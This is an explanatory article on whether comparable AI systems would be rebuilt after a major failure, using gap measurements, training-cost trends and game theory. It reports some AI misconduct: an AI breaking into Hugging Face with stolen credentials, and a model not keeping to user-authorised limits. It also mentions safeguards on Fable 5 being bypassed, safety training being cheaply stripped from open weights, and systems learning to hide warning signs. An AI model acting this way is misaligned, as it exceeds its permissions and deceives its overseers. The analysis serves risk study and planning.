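# After a major AI failure: would another powerful system be built, and how do societies prepare?

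## What counts as a repeat, and where does the question come from?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes serious harm, or looks likely to, its developer or a government can take it out of use. Preventing comparable systems is much harder, because everyone else with the means to build one would have to decide not to and stick to that decision. Researchers who study AI risk and officials who plan for emergencies therefore need to ask whether somebody would build another system as powerful after a shutdown, and whether that system would fail as well.

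The gap between the two jobs was visible in June 2026. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, AI models that the American company Anthropic had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order cut off foreign nationals, and the company suspended both models for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days later (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and customers regained access the next day. The model still existed during the suspension, but customers could not use it.

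### Definitions and a formula

A *major failure* is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm serious enough that its developer or a government withdraws it. The Fable 5 episode involved a withdrawal, but Anthropic's account of it includes no harm, so it does not meet this definition.

A *warning shot* is a harmful or nearly harmful event, short of irreversible catastrophe, that could change how people treat a danger. An event qualifies even if it leads to no withdrawal and everyone ignores it. One candidate is the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its own AI had got into Hugging Face's systems using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

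*Rebuilding* is the making of a system of similar or greater capability after a failure, by the same developer or another. The yardstick is what the system can do, so a new name or a new design makes no difference. Two borderline cases are best treated as rebuilding with no delay: a developer switches the old system back on, or a rival turns out to have had an equivalent all along. A *repeat* is a second major failure. It requires that somebody rebuilds and that the rebuilt system then fails, which gives a simple product:

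P(repeat) = P(rebuilding) × P(failure given rebuilding)

P stands for probability, and both factors must cover the same period. Suppose, using invented figures, that in the ten years after a first failure the chance of rebuilding is 90% and the chance that a rebuilt system fails badly is 20%. The chance of a repeat is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, or 18%. Someone who accepted those numbers would be nearly certain that another system would be built but would still think a second major failure within the decade unlikely. Halving either factor would lower the chance of a repeat to 9%.

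The second factor is a conditional probability, so it covers only futures in which somebody rebuilds, and these may not be typical. If a strict ban left only secretive builders, P(rebuilding) would drop, but those builders might face little outside scrutiny and have good reason to hurry. A measure that lowers the first factor could therefore raise the second. Estimating the two factors separately, without considering who would rebuild, can make their product too high or too low.

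### What a shutdown takes away

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers make one from computing power, data, algorithms and skilled staff. The computing power comes from special chips, which the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe in *AI Survival Stories* (2026) as scarce and extremely difficult to manufacture. The data is mostly text and other material that people have produced, and the algorithms adjust the model until it predicts that material well. This produces a very large file of numbers, the trained *weights*, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Replying to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat this file as what makes a model the model it is, so whoever has a working copy of the weights has the model.

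A shutdown affects only one of these five things: it ends the use of the weights, usually without deleting them. The chips stay in their data centres and can be used for other work. The data is still on disk, the algorithms are in company code and often in published papers, and the staff still know what they did, even if they move to a competitor. If the developer did erase every copy of the weights, it would have to pay for the training again, but it would already know a method that works. A government that wanted to remove more would have to seize chips or forbid research, and both measures go well beyond switching a system off.

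### Four ways to get another system

The simplest route is for the same developer to relaunch. In September 2026 OpenAI decided against releasing a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company said the model did not keep well enough to the limits of what users had authorised. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after the scrapped release, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Since OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 before the public had it, this was not a major failure, and the sequence is evidence about the first factor only. It shows that a developer may return quickly with a successor, but not whether the successor is safer. In a case like this, a regulator at least knows which organisation to contact, because the one that failed is also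 the one rebuilding.

A rival may also build an equivalent system, or have one already. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* notes that Fable 5 returned just as a Chinese model matched a leading American one on key cybersecurity benchmarks, which test skills such as finding flaws in software. Matching results on these tests do not show that the two models are equal in general. Anthropic makes a narrower but more relevant claim. The government had acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws, and Anthropic found that other companies' models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same ones. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the post reporting it also calls Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting such flaws. But if the result holds, the ability that caused the alarm was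 still available in other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn. Orders to one company cannot solve this problem, and industry-wide rules do not apply abroad unless other governments adopt them too.

*Open-weight models* are models whose developers publish the trained weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter them. Users can also strip out a model's safeguards by training a copy a little further, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. If a published model turned out to be dangerous, its developer could take down the download page but could not recall existing copies, so precautions have to come before publication. Theft would have much the same effect on weights that a company meant to keep private. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic is setting up new computing systems partly to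 make its weights harder to steal.

Finally, someone may build another powerful system in defiance of a ban. This presupposes that governments have agreed on one, and countries that never joined are an awkward case. In their replies, Cappelen and colleagues imagine that labour unrest leads Europe to ban AI development while the United States and China carry on. The countries without a ban could expect faster economic growth, which would give the others a strong incentive to drop out. A holdout breaks no rule that it accepted, but it can undermine the ban as a secret laboratory can, by making the ban too expensive for those who keep it. Enforcement would probably focus on chips, the one ingredient that is both hard to make and hard to hide, and there are proposals for monitoring how buyers use them.

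### The four survival stories

The worry about a next system is part of a wider argument about whether humanity will survive advanced AI. Cappelen and colleagues reduce that argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful (capable of threatening humanity's survival), and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think at least one premise is false, and the paper sorts the ways that could happen into four "survival stories".

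In two of the stories, the first premise is false because AI never becomes extremely powerful. Scientific barriers prevent it in *technical plateau*, and in *cultural plateau* humanity bans the necessary research. In the other two stories, extremely powerful systems do arrive. In *alignment*, they do not destroy humanity, because their goals give them no reason to. In *oversight*, some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

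The paper treats the stories as four layers of protection, any one of which is enough to prevent destruction. It estimates the chance of destruction by multiplying the chance that each layer fails, given that the ones before it have failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of holding, the chance of destruction is 6.25%; if each has only a 10% chance, it is about 66%. The paper also gives a shorter calculation with the same form as the formula for a repeat. Suppose the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us. Then there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful systems appear, and keeping the overall risk to 5% or less requires believing that alignment or oversight would work at least 75% of the time (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05). The formula for a repeat covers a different outcome, because people survive a major failure of the kind defined above and can make the same mistake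 again, while destruction in the paper's sense can happen only once.

In the technical plateau scenario, nobody can build even one extremely powerful system, so a second is not a concern, though weaker systems could still fail and be built again. The alignment scenario mostly avoids the problem too, because the next system would be as harmless as the last. The exception is a case where very intelligent systems want nothing from us and leave the Earth. The authors expect that AI companies would then go back to work on systems they could use. In that case, developers would build again without any accident, because the first systems were useless to them.

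The question matters in the cultural plateau scenario because a ban has to last. Accidents are one route to a ban that the paper considers, but however the ban comes about, it must be an equilibrium, meaning that the parties do not have enough to gain by leaving it. The paper looks at several versions. Governments could permit AI at roughly its present level and forbid anything stronger, but they would then have to police a fuzzy line. They could forbid machine learning altogether, on the ground that the danger comes from the optimisation algorithms at its core. They could even outlaw programming languages. The wider bans have clearer edges, but they ask people to give up far more, which makes compliance harder to maintain. In any version, one successful violation can end the plateau, however long the ban has lasted.

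Even when oversight succeeds, people will have to repeat it. Suppose overseers notice that a system is planning something terrible and shut it down with a working shutdown button. Other systems are still running elsewhere under different safeguards, and each needs the same oversight, so even small chances of a miss add up. A good safety record would not stop development either. The authors expect researchers to keep making systems more powerful for as long as the existing ones seem safe, and to give up some control in exchange for more capability. On this view, a successful shutdown is a routine event that people will have to carry out again on a system that is harder to control.

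The list of stories may not be complete. Leonard Dung points to a "multipolar" future with many superhuman systems, in which the well-behaved ones restrain the rest. In their reply to him and other critics, Cappelen and colleagues are happy to add this as a fifth story and do not claim that their classification is the only correct one. The question remains, though, because dangerous systems would keep turning up in a multipolar world and other AI systems would have to disable them.

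In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, though they think their challenges apply to shorter periods too. Emergency planners think in years. A low P(rebuilding) over three years might require only that a handful of companies hold back, but over three thousand years it would require a ban that outlasts every present government. A measure can therefore look worthwhile to a planner even if it looks hopeless over thousands of years. If *lasting stop* means a ban or shared restraint that keeps more powerful systems from being built for decades or longer, a ban that collapsed after fifty years would count as one but still fail the paper's test.

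A *pause*, a temporary halt to training, testing or deployment, is shorter still. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the early training of the company's next model by six weeks, from November to January. KTVU reports that he would extend the delay if safety progress by January did not satisfy the company. In the essay announcing the delay, he called stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable". The delay was meant to allow more time before the next system, which he plainly expected to be built.

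## How soon could someone else build a comparable system?

How soon someone could build a comparable system after a shutdown depends on what they already have. Someone with a copy of the withdrawn model's weights needs only chips to run it on, and could start within days. A company that trains frontier models might need a few months, or no time if it has already released a comparable one. A newcomer would have to raise money, obtain chips and hire people who have done this kind of work before. These resources determine the shortest possible delay, but someone must also want to rebuild.

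### When copies are already out

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them. It also loses the ability to monitor use, ban users and screen requests with automatic filters, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Removing the safeguards trained into the model can be very cheap. Disabling the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 cost about $200 in server fees, according to AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025).

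The testing for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how little a copied model depends on its developer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, downloaded the Chinese model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. If Z.ai had withdrawn GLM-5.2 the next day, CAISI's copy and everyone else's would still have worked. Running such a copy is also inexpensive. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, compared with about $85 with the older closed models they resembled.

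Most of the strongest models are *closed*: the developer keeps the weights, and customers use the model through the developer's service. If no copy of a closed model has leaked, a rival has to train its own. It can draw on the chips, methods and staff that a shutdown leaves in place. It also knows that such a system is possible, so it is less likely to spend heavily on an approach that leads nowhere.

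*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes two cases that suggest how long building a comparable system might take. It took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, to match OpenAI's GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. The first strong open model of this kind, DeepSeek-R1, followed four months later but did not fully catch up.

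### Measured gaps

Other closed models are the nearest substitutes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, and Google, Anthropic and Meta each had a model between 155 and 157. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the index could not reliably rank the four models. If a government had withdrawn any one of them that month, the other three companies would already have been offering a near replacement.

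The lead also changes often. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Epoch AI found that the top model on the index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median model led for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year, and the longest lead Epoch AI found after that was o1's, at about three months. Because a company can overtake its own earlier model, a different company may take longer than seven weeks to gain the lead.

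Open-weight models trail further behind. Epoch AI estimated that they lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed one in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, published in October 2025, was three months.

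For hacking skills, AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and warns against applying either figure to other abilities.

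Newer measurements differ. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave that figure for GLM-5.3, using a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted how many days after closed models open models reached the same scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177, so even two open models measured the same way can differ by almost three months.

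The estimated lag depends as much on the choice of tests as on the date. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models about two months older. CAISI tested the same model in April 2026, partly on unpublished problems, and found it about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which the model did badly.

### Falling training costs

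These gaps describe companies with large budgets. A different trend determines when smaller groups can follow. Researchers keep finding better ways to train models, so the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls over time. This is progress in *algorithmic efficiency*. If the need falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

computing power needed = original requirement ÷ rᵗ

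*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months, which makes r slightly less than 3. The 95% interval for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months, or an r between about 1.8 and 5.3. In two years, the requirement falls to a ninth if r = 3, and to a thirty-sixth if r = 6, a little above the top of that interval.

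Epoch AI's data allow a rough check. It estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later, scored seven points higher on the index and took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a sixth as many. The operations needed therefore fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, and the true rate should be higher, because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model. One weakness of this comparison is that a follower can train partly on a stronger model's answers (*distillation*), and reductions in computation made that way are possible only if someone else has already built the stronger model.

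The same calculation can be applied to GPT-5, a more recent model, which Epoch AI estimates used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure it labels speculative. Two years of progress would reduce the compute needed to 7.3 × 10²⁴ operations at the slower rate and 1.8 × 10²⁴ at the faster one. Moonshot used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. After two years, a developer with that much compute would have slightly too little to train a model comparable to GPT-5 at the slower rate, but enough to train three at the faster rate.

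Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed to run a model of a given ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. This progress comes from research, and would probably slow if companies stopped publishing or lost the chips they use for experiments.

### A worked timeline

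Suppose a government forces a developer to withdraw a model two months after release. If open models trail by four months, an open model of similar ability is about two months away. In general, the wait is the gap minus the time the model has been on the market, so it is longest when a model is withdrawn soon after release. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 three days after release, when almost the whole gap still lay ahead. The table applies the two-month example to the measurements above.

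| Measurement | What it covers | Gap | Wait after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, test scores | about 3 months | about 1 month |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open models, general index | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) | 2 months (4) |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking skills | 4 to 7 months | 2 to 5 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking skills | 6 to 7 months | 4 to 5 months |
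| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 months | about 6 months |

The subtraction assumes that the gap between open and closed models will stay the same. Each gap is the age of the closed model that today's best open model can match, while the wait for a match to the withdrawn model lies in the future. An unusually large advance would take longer to match. For example, Epoch AI put Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity.

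Three months after that announcement, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still well short of this level. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the model's sensational reception in July, when it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of web-page coding. A week later, the British and American institutes published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had asked it to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choosing, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In July, then, it could have replaced the leading models for web design but not for hacking.

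A withdrawal might also slow followers that rely on distillation, because they would lose the strongest model to learn from unless another company offered one just as good. But the wait could be shorter than the table suggests if a rival had an unreleased model. Epoch AI warns that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, so public comparisons miss these.

### Yudkowsky's two years

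In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He predicted that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well. He argued that this would happen because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He thought restraint by the strongest actors would only postpone the danger, because weaker ones would gain the same ability with a shrinking share of the world's computing power. In his view, only a worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would remove the deadline.

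No one has reached the capability Yudkowsky had in mind, so his claim remains untested, but we can check how quickly other developers matched a lesser milestone. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch AI's index. By 20 April 2026, less than nine months later, five other developers (Google, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba) had released models that scored at least as high on the same index. That is well under half of Yudkowsky's two years. Alibaba's model exceeded 150 by only a fraction of a point, far less than the margin of error, but four developers remain if it is excluded.

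On this evidence, two years looks like an overestimate for well-funded companies at or near the frontier. The evidence gives less support to the second half of the argument, about ever weaker actors, because all five of those developers are large or well-financed and none started from nothing in August 2025. Falling training costs make Yudkowsky's prediction plausible for smaller groups too, but even a ninth of a frontier training run is still far more than most organisations can afford.

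### Reasons the wait could be longer

Test scores may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 came within two percentage points of GPT-5.5 on a set of competition mathematics problems and within six on a public coding test. On PortBench, a coding test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. One likely explanation is that developers tune their models to public tests, which Epoch AI lists among the limitations of its own index. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are similarly mixed. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that it beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research test. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that it scored 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt to make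 such tuning harder.

A model that trails on private tests can still be good enough to do commercial work or cause damage. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, unlike DeepSeek-R1, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack. If a withdrawn model was dangerous because it passed some fixed level of skill, a rival only has to reach that level to be dangerous too, however far the frontier has moved by then.

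Chips are a firmer obstacle. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that limits on AI are enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. Shortages already seem to affect developers behind the leaders. The US government has tightened its rules on renting computing power in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, postponed releases as a result. American companies have also made distillation harder. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap between American and Chinese models could widen from the three to six months estimated in September to about nine. Some Chinese developers dispute that they depend on distillation, and DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips, so the effect may not last.

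Concentrated ownership of chips keeps newcomers out, but the companies that already own large stocks of them are the most able to replace a rival's model. A chip shortage also holds back training more than use, because running a model with published weights takes far fewer chips than training it did.

The gap could also widen if the leader sped up. Aguirre argues that once AI systems are as good at AI research as human researchers, progress will become very fast. Whoever got there first might then gain ground every month. Suppose a leader four months ahead begins to do research at three times its old speed, while its rivals continue at the same pace as before. After a year, the leader will have made three years of progress at the old pace and the rivals one, so the lead will have grown from 4 months to 28. If a failure stopped the leader then, its nearest rival would need more than two years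 to catch up. This assumes that the rivals' research doesn't speed up too. If they could buy access to the leader's models, or built their own research systems a few months later, much of the extra delay would disappear.

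## Why would anyone build again after seeing the failure?

A company that can replace a withdrawn model within months has also seen that model fail and knows roughly what went wrong. Nothing forces it to build a replacement. Competition is the usual explanation for why it would build one anyway.

The builder of a very capable system gets most of the gain, in revenue, prestige and perhaps a lasting lead, but everyone bears the losses if the system causes a disaster. Cappelen and colleagues point out that developers therefore leave much of the risk out of their calculations. A company that stops building also still faces the danger from its rivals' systems. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* applied the same reasoning to countries in September 2026, arguing that the United States may fall behind if it slows down and China does not. Axios called this a *prisoner's dilemma*,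 a situation where each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did.

Other reasons to build would also survive a failure. Cappelen and colleagues mention AI's many commercial uses and the satisfaction engineers take in making systems more powerful. *People will try to make ASI*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, predicts that companies and governments will treat most signs of danger as reasons to hurry, because a dangerous technology would be even worse in a rival's hands. It also expects developers to resist abandoning a system that cost them a fortune. They would rather keep training it until the warning signs disappear, which may only teach the system to hide them. If so, their reluctance to give up a system would make both rebuilding and a second failure more likely.

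Fear of a rival can lead people to help build a dangerous technology even if they have no wish to profit from it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, confided in colleagues and so set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

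### A game with two developers

A small game, with figures invented for illustration, makes the argument easier to test. Two developers each decide whether to build a system. A developer that builds alone gains 100, and if both build, each gains 50. Each system has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, which harms both developers equally, whoever caused it. Builders keep their gains even after a disaster, and two disasters do no more harm than one.

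If both build, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Suppose each party loses 300 in a disaster. A sole builder then expects 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 70, while the developer that stopped expects −30. If both build, each expects 50 − 0.19 × 300 = −7. The table shows a developer's expected result in this game and two others.

| Developer's choice | Rival's choice | Disaster costs 300 | Disaster costs 1,200 | Disaster costs 1,200, being left behind costs 100 |
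|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Stop | 70 | −20 | −20 |
| Stop | Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Build | −7 | −178 | −178 |
| Stop | Build | −30 | −120 | −220 |

When a disaster means a loss of 300, each developer does better by building, whatever its rival does. Building yields 70 rather than 0 if the rival stops, and −7 rather than −30 if the rival builds. The developers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both build and end at −7, although both would have had 0 if they had both stopped.

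When a disaster costs 1,200, stopping is better whatever the rival does, and competition gives neither developer a reason to build.

If a developer that stops alone also loses 100 for being left behind, each does best to copy the other. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part and otherwise do better chasing small game alone. Both developers would prefer that neither builds, but each will stop only if it trusts the other to stop too. With these figures, a developer should stop if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is below about 32%.

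### How a failure changes the game

A first failure can change which of these games developers are playing. If they had assumed a loss of 300 and then saw damage nearer 1,200, a prisoner's dilemma would become a game in which both prefer to stop. A higher estimate of the risk can have the same effect. If the loss is still 300 but each system's chance of disaster turns out to be 40%, stopping becomes the better choice in every case.

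But a failure can also make others want the technology. If a system breaks into a well-defended network, a government may see how capable it is and decide that it needs one too. That decision increases the loss from being left behind. If this loss were 300 instead of 100 in the third game, a developer would build if it thought there was more than about an 8% chance that its rival would.

The official explanation of the failure also affects whether developers build again. Suppose investigators blame a fault that developers think they can fix, and everyone now puts the risk at 2% per system. Even with a loss of 1,200, two builders would each expect to gain about 2.5, and building would be the better choice whatever the rival did. If the true risk were still 10%, each would face an expected loss of 178. Cappelen and colleagues think people will always be tempted to blame an accident on human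 error or on something that can be removed.

Shutting down one developer can lead another to start building. Suppose a developer loses 800 in a disaster and nothing by being left behind. While its rival is building, it should stay out, because it expects to lose 80 by staying out and 102 by joining in. If a regulator closes the rival's project, the developer should build, because it now expects to gain 20 by building and nothing by staying out.

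### Dependence on AI

Two developers who stop get 0 in the game, which assumes that nobody would miss the systems they gave up. Cappelen and colleagues expect this to become less true as AI systems grow more powerful, because people will work them into their personal lives, their culture and the economy, making further development harder to resist. They call these changes *points of no return*.

A small dependence on AI can be enough to give developers a reason to build when both would otherwise have stayed stopped. In the third game, suppose that any developer without the new system now loses 30 because its country has reorganised offices and hospitals around AI. If both stop, each gets −30. A developer that builds alone gets −20, so building is now better even when the rival has stopped. Both therefore build and each expects −178, although each would have lost only 30 if both had stopped.

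Dependence on one model is easier to escape than dependence on AI in general. Customers of a withdrawn model can switch if other companies sell something similar, so a regulator can remove one product with little disruption. Removing all comparable products would disrupt everyone who relied on them. Dependence is therefore a much greater obstacle to a general halt than to the shutdown of one system, and only a general halt would prevent rebuilding. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a prediction and do not estimate how much dependence would block a halt. People might also become more cautious about a technology they rely on after it fails.

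Cappelen and colleagues expect that giving up a little control over a safe system would bring a large increase in power, so a successful repair would not be a natural place to stop either. Axios reports a similar commercial pressure from users, who want fewer restrictions on AI agents that carry out tasks for them because the agents are more valuable when they can read emails and use the internet. AI companies say each extra permission can increase the risk of unintended actions.

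### Liability and reputation

If developers take too much risk because others bear the losses, the law could make them pay for those losses. Cappelen and colleagues contrast licensing, which requires a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it, with liability, which allows the release but makes the developer pay for any damage. If a disaster cost 300 to each of four parties (the builder, its rival and two bystanders), a builder that had to compensate the other three would lose 1,200 in total. Its expected payoff from building alone would be 100 − 120 = −20, so it would do better to stop.

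Liability deters a builder only if the builder can pay. If it would go bankrupt after losing 600, its expected loss is 60 and building is profitable again. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for the very large disasters that worry people most. Cappelen and colleagues also expect liability to prevent fewer accidents than licensing would.

Damage to a company's reputation doesn't depend on a court, but it may not last. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) gives several reasons why public pressure might fail to hold developers to a promise to stop: media attention fades, companies can try to turn public opinion against the restriction, and a company may accept some embarrassment for a very profitable model.

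### Is it really a race?

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, rejects the assumption that going fast is in a developer's interest. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she proposed trying to keep people from building dangerous machines, either instead of or as well as building a safer one first. One side can win an ordinary arms race, but Grace argued in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023) that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

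In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace distinguishes what people are doing from what their incentives reward. A room full of champions playing chess is not a chess tournament if all the prizes are for checkers. Similarly, companies may be racing even though the incentives do not reward speed. Grace thinks the distinction matters because developers use the supposed race to justify imposing heavy burdens on other people and giving up on coordination. She compares developers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so a city has little reason to want the biggest horse just because another city is hauling one in.

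An essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, works out when Grace's objection holds. It assumes that the first superintelligent system settles the outcome for everyone. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss in a disaster and q the chance that the winning system causes one. If the rival pauses, a builder expects (1 − q)W − qD, so pausing is better when

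q > W ÷ (W + D)

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 50% risk of disaster. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. The parties are in a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below the threshold and a stag hunt when it is above. In a stag hunt, they could keep an agreement to pause without punishing cheating, provided each could verify that the other was complying. The essay notes that Anthropic's Amodei and Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, have put the risk at 10% or more. If they also think a disaster would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good, they should prefer a mutual pause.

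This is a good answer to the claim that competition makes building inevitable, but it is a weaker reason to expect restraint, because a stag hunt has a second stable outcome in which everybody builds. The parties may also disagree about the risk. If one developer puts the chance of disaster at 15% and another puts it at 1%, and each would build only if it were below 10%, the second will build whatever the first does. Knowing this, the first may conclude that it should build too.

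### The unilateralist's curse

The more actors there are who could build again, the more likely it is that at least one will. Suppose ten actors could build again after a failure, and each independently has a 90% chance of abstaining. The chance that all ten abstain is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one builds is about 65%. For a 90% chance that all ten abstain, each would need about a 99% chance of abstaining.

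None of the ten has to be selfish or reckless. Bostrom and colleagues imagine N agents who all want what is best for everyone and who are each able to carry out some initiative, such as building another system. Nobody knows the initiative's true value. Each agent makes an estimate with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful initiative for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does is

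P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which an action's true value is −1 and agents' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has about a 16% chance of judging the action worthwhile and taking it. The chance that at least one agent acts is roughly 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. The most optimistic agent decides for everybody, and the larger the group, the further that agent's estimate tends to be from the truth. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It also threatens projects that need everyone to take part, such as a pause among developers, because one dissenter can spoil them.

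The 35% figure depends heavily on assuming that the actors decide independently. Developers who have seen the same failure, read the same investigation and answer to the same few governments probably would not decide independently. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the failure persuades them all, so that each abstains with probability 0.99, and a 20% chance that it leaves them divided, so that each abstains with probability 0.54. Each actor still abstains 90% of the time overall, but the chance that all ten abstain rises to 72%. However, if the failure leaves them divided, four or five of them are likely to build at the same time.

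Sensible actors would also ask why nobody else had gone ahead. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* uses the theory of jury voting to show that an actor's decision changes the outcome only if everyone else has abstained, and widespread abstention suggests that the others saw something wrong. In the essay's example, 15 actors have private impressions that are right 75% of the time. If they simply follow those impressions, there is about a 99% chance that somebody will carry out a harmful project. If they reason about the others, an actor with a favourable impression goes ahead only about 15% of the time, and the essay's formulas put the chance of a harmful project at roughly 43%. A majority vote would reduce it to less than 2%.

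Bostrom and colleagues similarly conclude that with four agents, each should act only if its estimate is a full standard deviation above zero, but they doubt that people can make such calculations in practice. An earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), offers simpler rules. Even letting the tallest member of the group decide would remove the bias towards action, though deferring to laws and institutions that already prevent people from acting alone would be better.

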